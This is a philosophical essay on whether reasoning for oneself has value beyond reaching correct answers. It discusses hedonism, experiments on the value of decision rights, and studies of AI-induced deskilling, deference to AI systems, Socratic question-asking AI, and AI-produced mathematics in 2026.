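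## The case that reasoning is valuable only as a means

Hedonism is the view that only pleasant experience is good in itself and only unpleasant experience is bad in itself. If it is true, Ruth's deliberation, her understanding and her right to decide are worth having only when they make somebody's life more pleasant or less painful. Ruth's brother will struggle to explain his complaint to a hedonist, because his father got the right treatment and the brother won't be upset if nobody tells him that the source made the decision.

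People can think reasoning is only a means without being hedonists. Veritists, who value true belief alone, think so, and someone who believed friendship and beauty were good in themselves might too. But hedonists defend the position most completely, because they also try to explain why so many people believe the opposite.

### Sidgwick's cool hour

Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), asked what people value when they value knowing something. He separated the passing thought from the feeling that goes with it, and from the relation between the mind and the fact that makes the thought true. He held that the thought by itself is neutral in value, so anyone who values knowing must want the feeling, some later effect on experience, or the relation to the fact.

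He took the last possibility seriously. A man may prefer a painful truth to a comfortable fiction even if he expects no benefit from it. If he later learns that the "truth" was false, he will think he chose wrongly. Since the experience was the same either way, it cannot have been what he wanted. Another man may prefer freedom and poverty to luxurious servitude because he hates being subject to someone else's will.

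Sidgwick gave two reasons for denying that things such as truth and freedom are good in themselves. First, on calm reflection, he could justify the importance people attach to them only by their contribution to the happiness of sentient beings. Second, he thought that ordinary people praise these things roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. In his view, knowledge impresses people most when somebody has shown its uses. They respect research with no obvious use partly because such research has often proved useful later, and they tend to complain of wasted effort when that seems unlikely. He also noted that both sides of the Victorian dispute over experiments on live animals generally argued in openly utilitarian terms.

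Sidgwick's appeal to what people judge in a cool hour settles little, since he admitted that several cultivated people regularly judged knowledge and art to be good apart from any pleasure. His evidence about praise is better, but it also fits the view that knowledge is valuable for its own sake. Suppose every discovery were worth 5 points for its own sake and anything from 0 to 100 for its uses. People who valued discoveries correctly would still rank them in order of usefulness. The 5 points would make a visible difference only when a discovery had almost no use, and even then people might reasonably complain if making it had used resources worth 20 points.

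Sidgwick was more persuasive about why people resist hedonism. Many pleasures come only to people who want something other than pleasure. A scholar who wants only the thrill of discovery may give up during the dull years before it. Sidgwick thought it indirectly rational to pursue truth and freedom for their own sakes. A hedonist can advise Ruth to care about understanding her father's case for its own sake, and expect her to be happier for it, while denying that understanding is good in itself. This makes it hard to refute hedonism by pointing out that sensible people value things other than pleasure.

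Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, argues that philosophers should take hedonism more seriously. He imagines a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and runs her own life, but enjoys none of it, and he doubts that this life has any value for her. If he is right, reasoning without enjoyment has no value for the person doing it. It may still add something when the person does enjoy it, since Moore showed how a part that is worth nothing alone can improve a whole. Crisp asks why reasoning could contribute alongside enjoyment but not without it. This is a fair question, but many things are valuable only in combination, as salt improves a soup though nobody wants to eat it alone.

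### A habit of valuing thought

Hedonists still have to explain why many people feel that Ruth loses something. They can do so with a debunking argument, which explains why people hold a belief without assuming it is true.

Fletcher (2007), in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution*, describes the version of this argument in Crisp's book *Reasons and the Good*. In Crisp's account, hunter-gatherers who brought back more food would have received a larger share and more esteem, so people came to value accomplishment. Valuing honesty and genuineness protected people from deception and helped them understand the world. Crisp wonders whether people who prize accomplishment for its own sake show "a kind of collective bad faith" that began with these practices.

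The argument extends easily to reasoning. For nearly all of human history, people who thought hard about a serious question usually did better than people who didn't, and nobody had an infallible source to ask. Parents praised thinking, schools rewarded it, and natural selection may have favoured people who liked it. People with this history would feel uneasy about Ruth's shortcut whether or not she lost anything by it, so their unease is poor evidence of a loss. Similarly, visitors to a tall building often feel uneasy when they step onto a glass floor, even though they know it will hold them.

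If this is right, Howell's lasting unease about the brain scanner proves little about whether reasoning has value beyond its answers, since a feeling can persist without a reason, as when someone standing on a glass floor stays afraid even with no reason to be.

But Crisp concedes, as Fletcher reports, that the evolutionary story by itself cannot debunk the value of accomplishment. Natural selection presumably favoured people who could count, but that is no reason to doubt arithmetic. Fletcher's main objection is that pleasure has the same kind of history. Early humans who enjoyed eating and mating would have left more descendants, and so would those who enjoyed learning about their surroundings. If such a history casts doubt on the value of accomplishment, it casts equal doubt on the value of pleasure, the one thing hedonists want to keep.

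Crisp tries to separate the two by observing that cultures differ in how much they prize individual achievement, whereas all human beings have sought pleasure and avoided pain. This only partly helps, because evolution would also explain why everyone seeks pleasure. Pain is a better example for hedonists, because someone with toothache doesn't have to be taught that it is bad. Katz (2008) thinks that science could undermine judgments about pleasure by showing that they are recent adaptations for social cooperation, or confirm that they respond to something deep in human biology. But even if science confirmed them, the toothache example would show only that experiences matter, and hedonists also have to show that nothing else does.

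The debunking argument works better against a general unease about ready-made answers than against more selective reactions. People readily trust a stranger's directions to a stadium and let somebody else manage their pensions, but many would hesitate to let others decide what they should think of boxing or whom they should marry. A simple habit of prizing thought should make them uneasy about all four. A debunker can reply that a useful habit would be selective, because strangers seldom gain by lying about the way to a stadium, while people who arrange other people's marriages often have interests of their own. That is plausible for marriage but less so for boxing, since a friend who condemns boxing has nothing obvious to gain. These selective reactions therefore deserve some weight, though probably less than philosophers who rely on them tend to assume.

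### Paying to decide

Economists have measured how much people will give up to make a decision themselves. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) put volunteers in pairs. One member of each pair, the principal, began with the right to run a joint project, which meant choosing a version of it and deciding how much effort to put in. More effort cost more and made success more likely. The principal could pass this right to her partner, and she stated the minimum effort he would have to make for her to do so. At that minimum, she should have found the gamble in which she ran the project and the gamble in which he ran it equally attractive.

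The researchers then offered the principals the same gambles as plain lotteries, with no project to run, and measured the smallest certain sum each would accept in place of each lottery. A principal who placed no value on control should have named the same sum for both. Suppose instead that she valued the lottery based on her own control at 100 points and the one based on her partner's at 120. Since she had treated the two as equal when control was at stake, control itself must have been worth 20 points to her. A large majority of the principals valued control, and the average gap was roughly a sixth of the lottery's value. Dislike of risk can't explain the gap, because the lotteries carried the same risks as the original gambles.

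Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023), in *The intrinsic value of decision rights*, repeated the experiment with individuals and also tested teams. FORRT's *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the replication as successful and quotes them as confirming the results for individuals "with remarkable accuracy". Teams that agreed easily put little or no value on keeping the right to decide, while teams that quarrelled put a very high value on it. Both kinds of team had the same control, so this difference is odd if control is good in itself.

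Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, found the same preference in France and Japan and tried to separate three motives for it. People might want independence from others, power over others, or self-reliance, roughly the wish for an outcome to depend on oneself. Only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country.

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) comes closer to testing a choice between one's own answer and somebody else's. Participants could bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. If they had cared only about money, their own estimates of who would be right would have led them to bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions. They did so in 64.9%, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

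These experiments show that many people want control and will pay for it, but wanting something doesn't make it good. Some lottery players insist on picking their own numbers, although this doesn't improve their chance of winning. A hedonist can say that the participants enjoyed being in charge and paid for that enjoyment, and a debunker can say that the researchers measured the habit that needs debunking. The principals may not have known that they were paying, because the researchers worked out the price by comparing choices made in two parts of the experiment. Some principals might have changed their minds if they had seen it.

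A preference for control may also come from distrust. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of people who negotiated with help from AI systems, participants who preferred an adviser to a delegate mostly said they wanted to keep "full control". The researchers suggest that handing over all authority may reduce people's sense of autonomy, but they proposed this after seeing the results and also discuss a general aversion to algorithms. Distrust explains less in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about giving tasks to AI agents, which concludes that people also value taking part in an activity, beyond its result.

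On one theory of well-being, a person's life goes well when she gets the things she wants for their own sake. If that theory is true, and the participants wanted control for its own sake, their preference makes control good for them. But then deciding has no such value for people who don't care about it, and most defenders of reasoning want to claim more than that. The experiments are also better evidence about the value of having the authority to decide than about the value of reasoning, because a principal who ran her project by tossing a coin would have had just as much control.

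### People who cannot reason

Hedonists can also claim that pleasure is open to nearly everyone. A baby can enjoy a bath, and someone with a severe cognitive disability who will never follow an argument can enjoy music and company. If reasoning is good in itself, these people lack something good, and valuing it this way may seem to rank them below everyone else. The worry has historical grounds. The law of Kant's time put women under guardians, and Mill excused despotism over peoples he considered backward.

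The best reply separates how well a person's life goes from how much the person matters. *The Elements of Well-Being* describes the objective list theory, on which a life goes better the more pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy it contains. A person can have little of one of these goods and plenty of the others. A woman who cannot reason but loves her sisters and laughs every day may well have a better life than a lonely logician. Her claim to other people's care doesn't depend on whose life is better, just as a doctor with two patients should not treat one first because that patient has the better life.

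Some people who prize reasoning can't use this reply. If human beings have dignity because they can reason, as many readers take Kant to have held, then those who cannot reason need some other claim to it. Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, argues in *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005) that moral standing does not rest on such capacities, and she emphasises relationships such as being somebody's child. Perfectionists like Hurka face a different difficulty, because his theory implies that a person without theoretical and practical reason misses much of what makes a human life good. The loss would be smaller on a theory that recognised more kinds of goods.

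The view still implies some loss, and some people will find even that insulting. But hedonists have to say something similar about people too depressed to enjoy anything, and nobody accuses hedonists of despising the depressed. Ruth's father, in his coma, can't reason and presumably can't feel pleasure, yet everyone at the hospital takes for granted that he matters.

### How much reasoning is worth

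People who say that truth and freedom are good in themselves have to say how much of each is worth giving up for the other, and how much pain either could justify. Sidgwick argued that they need a common standard to do this, and said he had never found a serious candidate apart from happiness.

For a single decision, the crude formula for Raz's two conditions can be extended to sources that sometimes err. Let *p* now be the probability that Ruth is right if she works out the answer herself, and *q* the probability that the source is right. A wrong answer costs *L*, and reasoning is worth *R* apart from its results. If she reasons, she gains *R* and can expect to lose (1 − *p*)*L* through error. If she asks, she can expect to lose (1 − *q*)*L*. Reasoning for herself is therefore better only when

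*R* > (*q* − *p*)*L*.

Suppose she is choosing a restaurant. She picks a good one 70% of the time, and the source does so 95% of the time, so *q* − *p* is 0.25. She should choose for herself only if doing so is worth more to her than a quarter of the harm of a bad dinner. On average, she would have one extra bad dinner every four evenings, which some people who enjoy choosing would accept.

Suppose daughters in Ruth's position choose the right treatment 85% of the time when they decide unaided, and the source is always right. The difference is 0.15, so three in twenty fathers would get the wrong treatment because their daughters did not ask the source. If each mistake is as bad for the father as losing four good years, the right-hand side is 0.15 × 4, or 0.6 of a year. Ruth's reasoning would have to be worth more than seven months of her father's life, and few daughters would say it is worth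 that much.

On these figures, people should reason for themselves about minor choices, such as what to have for dinner, and ask the source about matters of life and death. That is a problem for anyone who thinks reasoning matters most on serious questions. They can reply that *R* is also larger on serious questions. If it grows in proportion to the stakes, so that *R* = *rL*, then *L* cancels out and reasoning is better whenever *r* is greater than the gap in accuracy, *q* − *p*. In Ruth's case, thinking the decision through would have to be worth more than 15% of the harm of getting it wrong, which is hard to believe when her father suffers the harm. The claim would be much easier to defend if the source were only one percentage point more accurate than Ruth.

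Ruth can ask first and reason afterwards, although the formula treats these as alternatives. That way she avoids the errors and keeps much of the value of reasoning, so *R* should include only what she can't get later, such as finding the answer unaided. The formula also counts *R* even when she is wrong. If reasoning has this value only when it leads to the right answer, its expected value is *pR*, and *R* has to exceed 0.6 ÷ 0.85 of a year, or about eight and a half months.

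The formula leaves out several other things. The week of deliberation may be miserable for Ruth, but it may also improve her judgment for when her mother falls ill. She has to estimate *p* and *q*, and if she overrates her own judgment, she will reason when she should ask. The formula also weighs her gain against her father's loss as if both belonged to one person, while Enoch's argument about moral risk suggests that she should be much more reluctant to gamble with his interests than with her own.

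Sidgwick's demand for a common standard is a weaker objection to the formula than it appears. A person can use the formula by asking how many extra mistakes she would accept to decide for herself, without first converting everything into pleasure. Hedonists have no exact measure either, since they must guess how many pleasant evenings would make up for a bereavement. But the formula can't determine who is entitled to decide. If it favours the source, Ruth has a reason to ask, but that doesn't permit the hospital to ask on her behalf.

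## AI systems that supply the answers

Ruth's source never makes mistakes, but every AI system that people use does. Someone who takes its answer on trust may end up with a false belief and no idea why she holds it. If she asks often enough, she may also get worse at reasoning and so miss more of the system's mistakes. In practice these losses occur together, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. A doctor who has become worse at spotting tumours has lost a skill that helps her patients, but measuring that skill cannot show whether she has lost anything that would matter if the machine were perfect.

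### What happens to people's skills

In the best-known trial, published in *PNAS* in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues followed nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school through four ninety-minute mathematics sessions. They randomly assigned whole classes to practise with only their books and notes, with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints prepared by teachers and held back the answers. On the practice problems, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than students with only books, and those with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. All the students then sat an exam without help. Those who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised with books, while the hint-giving version made no significant difference to exam scores.

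The plain chatbot solved only about half of the practice problems correctly, so bad explanations may have caused some of the harm. But many students had just asked it for the answer, which would have taught them little even if it had always been right. The students who had used the plain chatbot also did not think they had learned less than the others.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial published in January 2026. They asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to write code with a library they had not used before, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner, which could have been chance, but averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for the developers who coded by hand. Within the assisted group, developers who asked for explanations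 did better than those who let the assistant write the code. However, the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

Because both trials were randomised, the AI systems probably caused the lower scores. But both tested people almost immediately, so neither can show what happens to someone who uses AI for ten years, or whether the students would have caught up after a week of revision.

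A 2025 study of Polish endoscopists by Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, covers a longer period but is weaker evidence about causes. Four clinics had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and their doctors then used it for only some patients. The researchers looked only at examinations without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. All 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the drop. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the system. The clinics also carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may overlook more growths.

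If the doctors did lose skill, that is an instrumental harm. It hurts patients whose doctor has to work without the system, or with one that misses something. If the system found every growth and never broke down, the lost skill would not harm patients.

Relying on a fallible system can do a lot of harm even if the system gets no worse. Suppose it misses 50 growths in every thousand and the doctor catches half of those, so 25 get past both. If she comes to rely on it and catches only ten of the 50, 40 get past. But if the makers improve the system until it misses only ten in a thousand, patients are better off than they were at the start, even if the doctor has stopped looking at the screen. The instrumental case for keeping up one's skills therefore weakens as the systems improve, although somebody still has to check that they have improved.

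None of these studies measured whether people lost anything that would matter apart from its effect on future performance. The developers' quiz comes closest, because it tested their understanding of the ideas behind the library as well as their ability to find mistakes in code. Their lower scores suggest that they understood less, but no quiz could show that understanding is worth having for its own sake.

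### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks how a user should treat the output of a system more reliable than she is. He thinks some AI systems are already epistemic authorities, meaning roughly that they are much better placed than the user to find the truth in some field and can help her find it. On his view, a system can have this status without having beliefs or intending to tell anyone anything.

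He compares two accounts of deference. On the first, which he calls AI preemptionism, the system's output replaces the user's own reasons. A radiologist who gets the output "no tumour" should stop counting the faint shadow that had worried her. Zagzebski has defended this attitude towards human authorities, and the argument for it comes partly from Raz. If an authority has a better record than you do, you will be right most often by believing what it tells you, and mixing in your own opinion can only make you less accurate. On the second account, the total evidence view, the radiologist adds the output to the reasons she already has. It is often a very weighty reason, but she still counts the shadow as evidence.

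Lange prefers the second account because he thinks AI systems strengthen three old objections to the first. An authority can overlook something the user knows, and a system's impressive record may lead her to assume that it has already considered her reasons. People can also keep deferring to a bad authority, and Lange thinks AI systems don't show the hesitation or self-contradiction that exposes a bad human expert. Finally, if a doctor gives up her own grounds for a diagnosis and the system gives her only a verdict, her only remaining ground is that the system produced it.

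The second objection is overstated for chatbots, which contradict themselves fairly often, as a user can find out by asking the same question twice in different words. The first objection is the most serious, because it describes something a sensible user can act on. For example, a system that reads scans may not have the information that the patient had pneumonia last month.

Lange's account is closer to the first view than its name suggests. He says a user should withhold or revisit her deference in four situations: when the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, and when she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider. Otherwise she should defer. Only the last condition involves her own thinking about the question. She could apply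 the other three by thinking about the system, as Ruth could judge the people who checked her source without thinking about her father.

How much the choice between the accounts matters depends on how reliable the system is. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question about each scan and is right 70% of the time, while a system is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of hers. They will disagree about 34 scans in a hundred, and the system will be right in 27 of those. If the doctor always follows the system, she will be right 90% of the time. If she follows it in only half of their disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right 80% of the time, which is the kind of loss preemptionists warn about.

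But a doctor who weighs her evidence properly will follow the system in all 34 disagreements instead of splitting them evenly, unless something about a particular scan makes her unusually sure. By comparing her opinion with the system's, she also learns which diagnoses are less certain, which she couldn't do if she had discarded her own opinion. The two have a 95% chance of being right when they agree, but the system has only a 79% chance of being right when they disagree, so she can send those 34 scans to a colleague.

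Now suppose the system is right 99.9% of the time. If it disagrees with the same doctor, it still has a 99.8% chance of being right, so asking a colleague would hardly be worth the trouble. She would have to be more than 99.9% sure of her own reading to overrule it. The two accounts now lead to nearly the same conduct, and with an infallible system they would lead to exactly the same conduct. Lange's preference is therefore well founded for today's systems, but only because they make mistakes.

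His other arguments depend on them too. He says the total evidence view keeps experts engaged, so their skills don't decline, and gives a reason for human oversight that concerns truth as well as morality. It also explains why people are right to distrust a system that has not proved reliable. These are good reasons for a hospital, but they all concern guarding against error, and none would give Ruth a reason to think for herself.

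Weighing is also difficult in practice. A doctor has to form her own judgment before she can add it to the system's, and she will contribute less if years of relying on the system have weakened her judgment. She would probably have to read each scan before looking at the output, and she may not have time for that if she has forty scans to read before lunch. A hospital could ask her to do this for a random tenth of the scans, which would keep her in practice and provide a continuing check on the system.

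### Reasons on the screen

Lange's complaint that AI systems return verdicts without reasons fits an image classifier better than a chatbot, which will give as many reasons as a user asks for. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can make deference worse. Many current systems generate intermediate text, called a "chain of thought", before the final answer. This tends to improve the answer, but the text does not always match the process that produced it. Users often see only a summary of the text, which a smaller model may have written.

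The paper argues that displayed reasoning steps make an AI system seem able to think, and that its reputation for superior knowledge then makes it seem worth deferring to. It cites research in which people trusted an AI system more when it gave an explanation, even though the explanation's content was random. It concludes that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for reasons. The paper is an argument, not a trial, and it describes some of its evidence as anecdotal.

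The warning is sound when it concerns how a system reached its answer. But an explanation can also show why the answer is correct, and then it doesn't matter how the explanation was produced. A student can check the textbook's picture of dots for adding up odd numbers herself, so the picture would be just as good if a chatbot had guessed the answer first and produced the picture afterwards.

Whether reasons help therefore depends on whether the user can check them. If a chatbot justified comfort care to Ruth by citing a remark her father had made, she could ask his friends whether he had said it and judge for herself how much it mattered. She would be much less able to check an explanation of how two of his drugs interact, which might contain one false statement among five true ones and still read just as smoothly. Telling users never to ask for reasons would protect them from explanations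 they can't check, but they would also lose the ones they can, which give them their best chance of understanding the answer.

### Systems that ask questions

Designers could also build systems that hold back their answers and help users find their own. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) proposes this in response to a dilemma. People now face more complicated choices than they can manage. If they refuse help from AI, they may lose agency, the ability to get things done effectively. If they let AI systems frame and recommend their choices, they may lose autonomy, because their own priorities will no longer determine where they end up.

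Koralus treats nudging as an early, small-scale version of the problem. A nudge changes what people do without removing any of their options, as when an employer enrols everyone in a pension plan and lets them opt out. He accepts that some nudges are legitimate, but he worries about an AI system that nudges everybody at once, in every choice they make. He calls the result "autocomplete for life" and thinks it could turn soft paternalism into a kind of soft totalitarianism.

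The Cosmos Institute, a non-profit founded by Brendan McCord, whom Koralus cites, has a similar worry. It saw a warning in an internet joke about "Claude Boys", teenagers who consult Anthropic's chatbot Claude before every decision and do what it says. Such a boy is freer than the people under Tocqueville's guardians, since he can put his phone away. But he has even fewer settled aims than the woman of twenty choosing a career, and he may never form any of his own. This would be a loss even if Claude's advice were always good. Some of it will be bad, so he will also make mistakes that he has no practice in noticing.

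Koralus wants AI systems to work more like Socrates. They would keep complexity manageable, ask questions that prompt people to think, and let people judge for themselves. He also argues that this approach would benefit the community. In his view, human truth-seeking depends on decentralised learning, in which many people adapt to what they find out, and central steering would inhibit that learning.

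Ruth's case shows why this could matter. Suppose ten thousand families face her choice in a year. If they think about it separately, they will decide differently, and some will learn things that appear in no guideline, such as how relatives feel two years later. If one system frames the choice for all of them, a mistake in the framing will reach every family, and few will have acted differently enough to reveal it. This is a strong argument against relying on one fallible adviser, much as a hundred independent judges are better than a hundred copies of one. The argument would not apply to an adviser that could not err. A system that asks questions can also have this problem, because if all ten thousand families answer the same six questions, they may all overlook something those questions leave out.

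Of these studies, the one of the hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish school comes closest to testing the proposal. Encouragingly, the chatbot avoided the harm that the plain chatbot did. But although its users did far better in practice than students with books, they did no better in the exam. Its hints also led towards answers that the teachers already knew, whereas Koralus has open-ended inquiry in mind.

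Asking people questions may not leave them free to reach their own conclusions. In the *Meno*, Socrates questions a slave boy who has never learned geometry about how to draw a square with twice the area of another. The boy guesses that its sides should be twice as long, then one and a half times as long, and sees both times that he is wrong. Socrates then draws the diagonal of the original square and asks about the square built on that line, which is the right size. Socrates claims that he has only asked questions, but he supplied the idea of using the diagonal.

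The boy still has some protection because he can count the triangles in the drawing, and the count would have come out wrong if Socrates had drawn the wrong line. Ruth has no similar check. A system could ask her what her father used to say about living on machines, or whether he would have wanted to meet his grandchildren. Both are fair questions, but several like the first would push her towards comfort care, and several like the second would push her towards the ventilator. Either way, the system would steer her without her noticing, as the source could have done through a nurse's well-timed question.

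Koralus's argument about nudges makes this objection harder for him to answer. Cass Sunstein, who helped develop nudge theory, holds that "choice architecture" is inevitable because people always choose within some frame. Koralus replies that a frame nobody designed is not architecture, just as an old city that grew gradually is not an example of urban planning. That is a reasonable reply to Sunstein, but somebody does design a questioning system, and training shapes which questions it asks. Koralus also points out that large framing effects are much harder to find than popular books suggest, and that experience can reduce them. This helps him more, because if people's conclusions seldom depend on how a question is put, a questioner has little power over them.

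Researchers could test how much a chatbot that only asks questions can influence people's decisions. They could give people a hard decision to think through with one of two such chatbots, one secretly instructed to lead them towards the first option and the other towards the second. If people's decisions follow the secret instructions, questions can steer people, as advice can. The researchers could then compare people who use a chatbot without secret instructions to people who think alone or talk to a friend, since friends also steer decisions.

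Sometimes a system should answer a question instead of asking its own, even if its questions would be perfectly neutral. A man who asks whether his chest pain needs an ambulance should get an answer. If Ruth plainly asks what the system has concluded, refusing to tell her would be no better than hiding the source from her for her own good.

The published rules for some leading models leave this choice mostly to the user. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should protect people's epistemic autonomy, and that reliance is acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but the situation is different if she has said that she wants to improve. The constitution adds that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one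 person doing the same. OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda.

These rules mainly protect respect for the user's reason and do less to encourage its use, so they would let a Claude Boy carry on if he really would endorse his way of living. But his reliance on Claude may have shaped what he would endorse, a problem that also arises with Mill's contented subjects. Under a stricter rule, Claude would decide that the boy ought to think more, which would be another way of managing his life. The documents also describe only what the companies want their models to do, and testing is needed to find out how well the models do it.

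### A proof too long to read

A computer can sometimes check a mathematical answer completely, which removes most of the doubt that it is correct. Mill thought mathematics was the one subject in which all the argument is on one side, so nobody needs an opponent to understand it. Mathematicians therefore came close to Ruth's position in the autumn of 2026, when they had answers they could trust but had not worked out themselves.

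On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they covered 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also supplied proofs of many of them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step.

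The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, puts the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42%; the rest depend on human readers.

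Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Knowing how often the model fails, and on which problems, would help readers judge how far to trust its unchecked proofs.

A second announcement left much less room for doubt about the answer. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The 1859 hypothesis says that certain points where a particular function equals zero all lie on one line, and it is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of about 17 million lines in the language Lean. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematics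 library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. They had used several independent checking programs, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why having one computer program check another isn't circular. An AI model works statistically and can be wrong in unpredictable ways, while Lean's checker is a small program that applies fixed logical rules. Programmers have also written versions of the checker in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another. People still had to confirm that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that they did. The Clay Mathematics Institute will not consider paying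 its million-dollar prize until the proof has appeared in an eligible publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it.

Alpöge says he is presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He is rather like Matheson's student Dana before she saw why De Morgan's rule holds, except that he has no professor who already understands the whole proof.

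A correct proof is very valuable even if nobody understands it. Mathematicians have published many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they can now drop that assumption. They can also stop looking for a counterexample. Someone who thinks that only answers matter could say that mathematicians got nearly everything they wanted on 21 November.

William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century, had argued against this view in 1994, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. His example was the four-colour theorem, which says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by using a computer to check a large number of cases. Thurston thought that their proof was controversial because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that doubts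 about its truth had little to do with it. He held that mathematicians succeed by helping people think more clearly about mathematics, rather than by proving a certain number of theorems.

Early in his career, Thurston was something like an oracle himself. He proved theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians began to leave the field. His papers contained the results and proofs but did little to pass on his way of thinking. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into helping others think about the subject as he did, and that field grew.

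This story partly supports an instrumental view. Thurston's colleagues needed his way of thinking to prove further theorems, and people who can get theorems from a machine don't need it for that purpose. But he treated human understanding as the aim of mathematics, not only as a way to produce more results, and that aim remains even when machines produce the results.

Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, consider what is left of this view if machines can do everything that mathematicians do. They extend the equal-answers comparison to whole papers by imagining two identical ones, one written by a human without AI and one entirely by a machine. They conclude that both offer a reader the same mathematics. But a human paper used to be evidence that somebody had engaged with the ideas, and readers can no longer presume this. That evidence was always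 imperfect, because a person could write a correct paper by mechanical manipulation without much grasp of what it meant. Their own essay doesn't fit neatly into either category, since they disclose that they used ChatGPT to develop and refine its ideas.

They distinguish knowledge, the stock of established results, from three other parts of mathematics. Understanding is a grasp of how a body of ideas fits together. "Making sense" is the slower work of fitting new results into mathematics as a whole, which may require changing the whole, as geometers did after the discovery of non-Euclidean geometry. "Figuring out" means finding the concepts and questions that make an inquiry possible. When the Lean community certified Alpöge's proof, mathematicians gained knowledge and could say publicly why they accepted the theorem. They still had to find out why the argument works, which of its ideas matter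 and where else those ideas might lead. Critics similarly complained that OpenAI's manuscripts answered many questions but raised few, and asked where the conjectures were.

These distinctions describe what a bare proof leaves out, but, as Hadari and Koberda admit, they don't show that only people can supply it. Some mathematicians already say that chatbots explain papers better than the papers' authors do, and machines may come to surpass people in the other activities too. Hadari and Koberda also consider an extreme case in which the frontier of mathematics is permanently beyond human understanding, even with the best possible explanations. People could then understand older mathematics but not the new results, and nothing they worked out would add to the subject.

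Hadari and Koberda think people should keep doing mathematics even when AI systems supply the answers. They hold that participating in intellectual life is part of human flourishing, and that someone who works through a theorem exercises valuable capacities even if others already know the result. They conclude that present generations should preserve the teaching and communities that future people would need if they wanted to take part. This perfectionist argument assumes that such activity has a value that hedonists and veritists deny. Hadari and Koberda acknowledge a closely related gap, saying they know of no proof from non-moral premises that human self-governance has intrinsic value.

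There is also a practical argument for preserving the tradition of human mathematics. Mathematicians learn by doing work that machines can now do for them. If this training died out, machines might not be able to restore it. So even someone who doubts that doing mathematics is good in itself has some reason to preserve the tradition, if she thinks she might be wrong or that later generations might want it.

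Other mathematicians disagreed about OpenAI's release. Infobae quotes Michael Douglas of Harvard, who welcomed a new era for mathematics, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a display of power, not scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, which OpenAI had consulted, took a milder view. It said that publication begins a process and that people need time to understand the work, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

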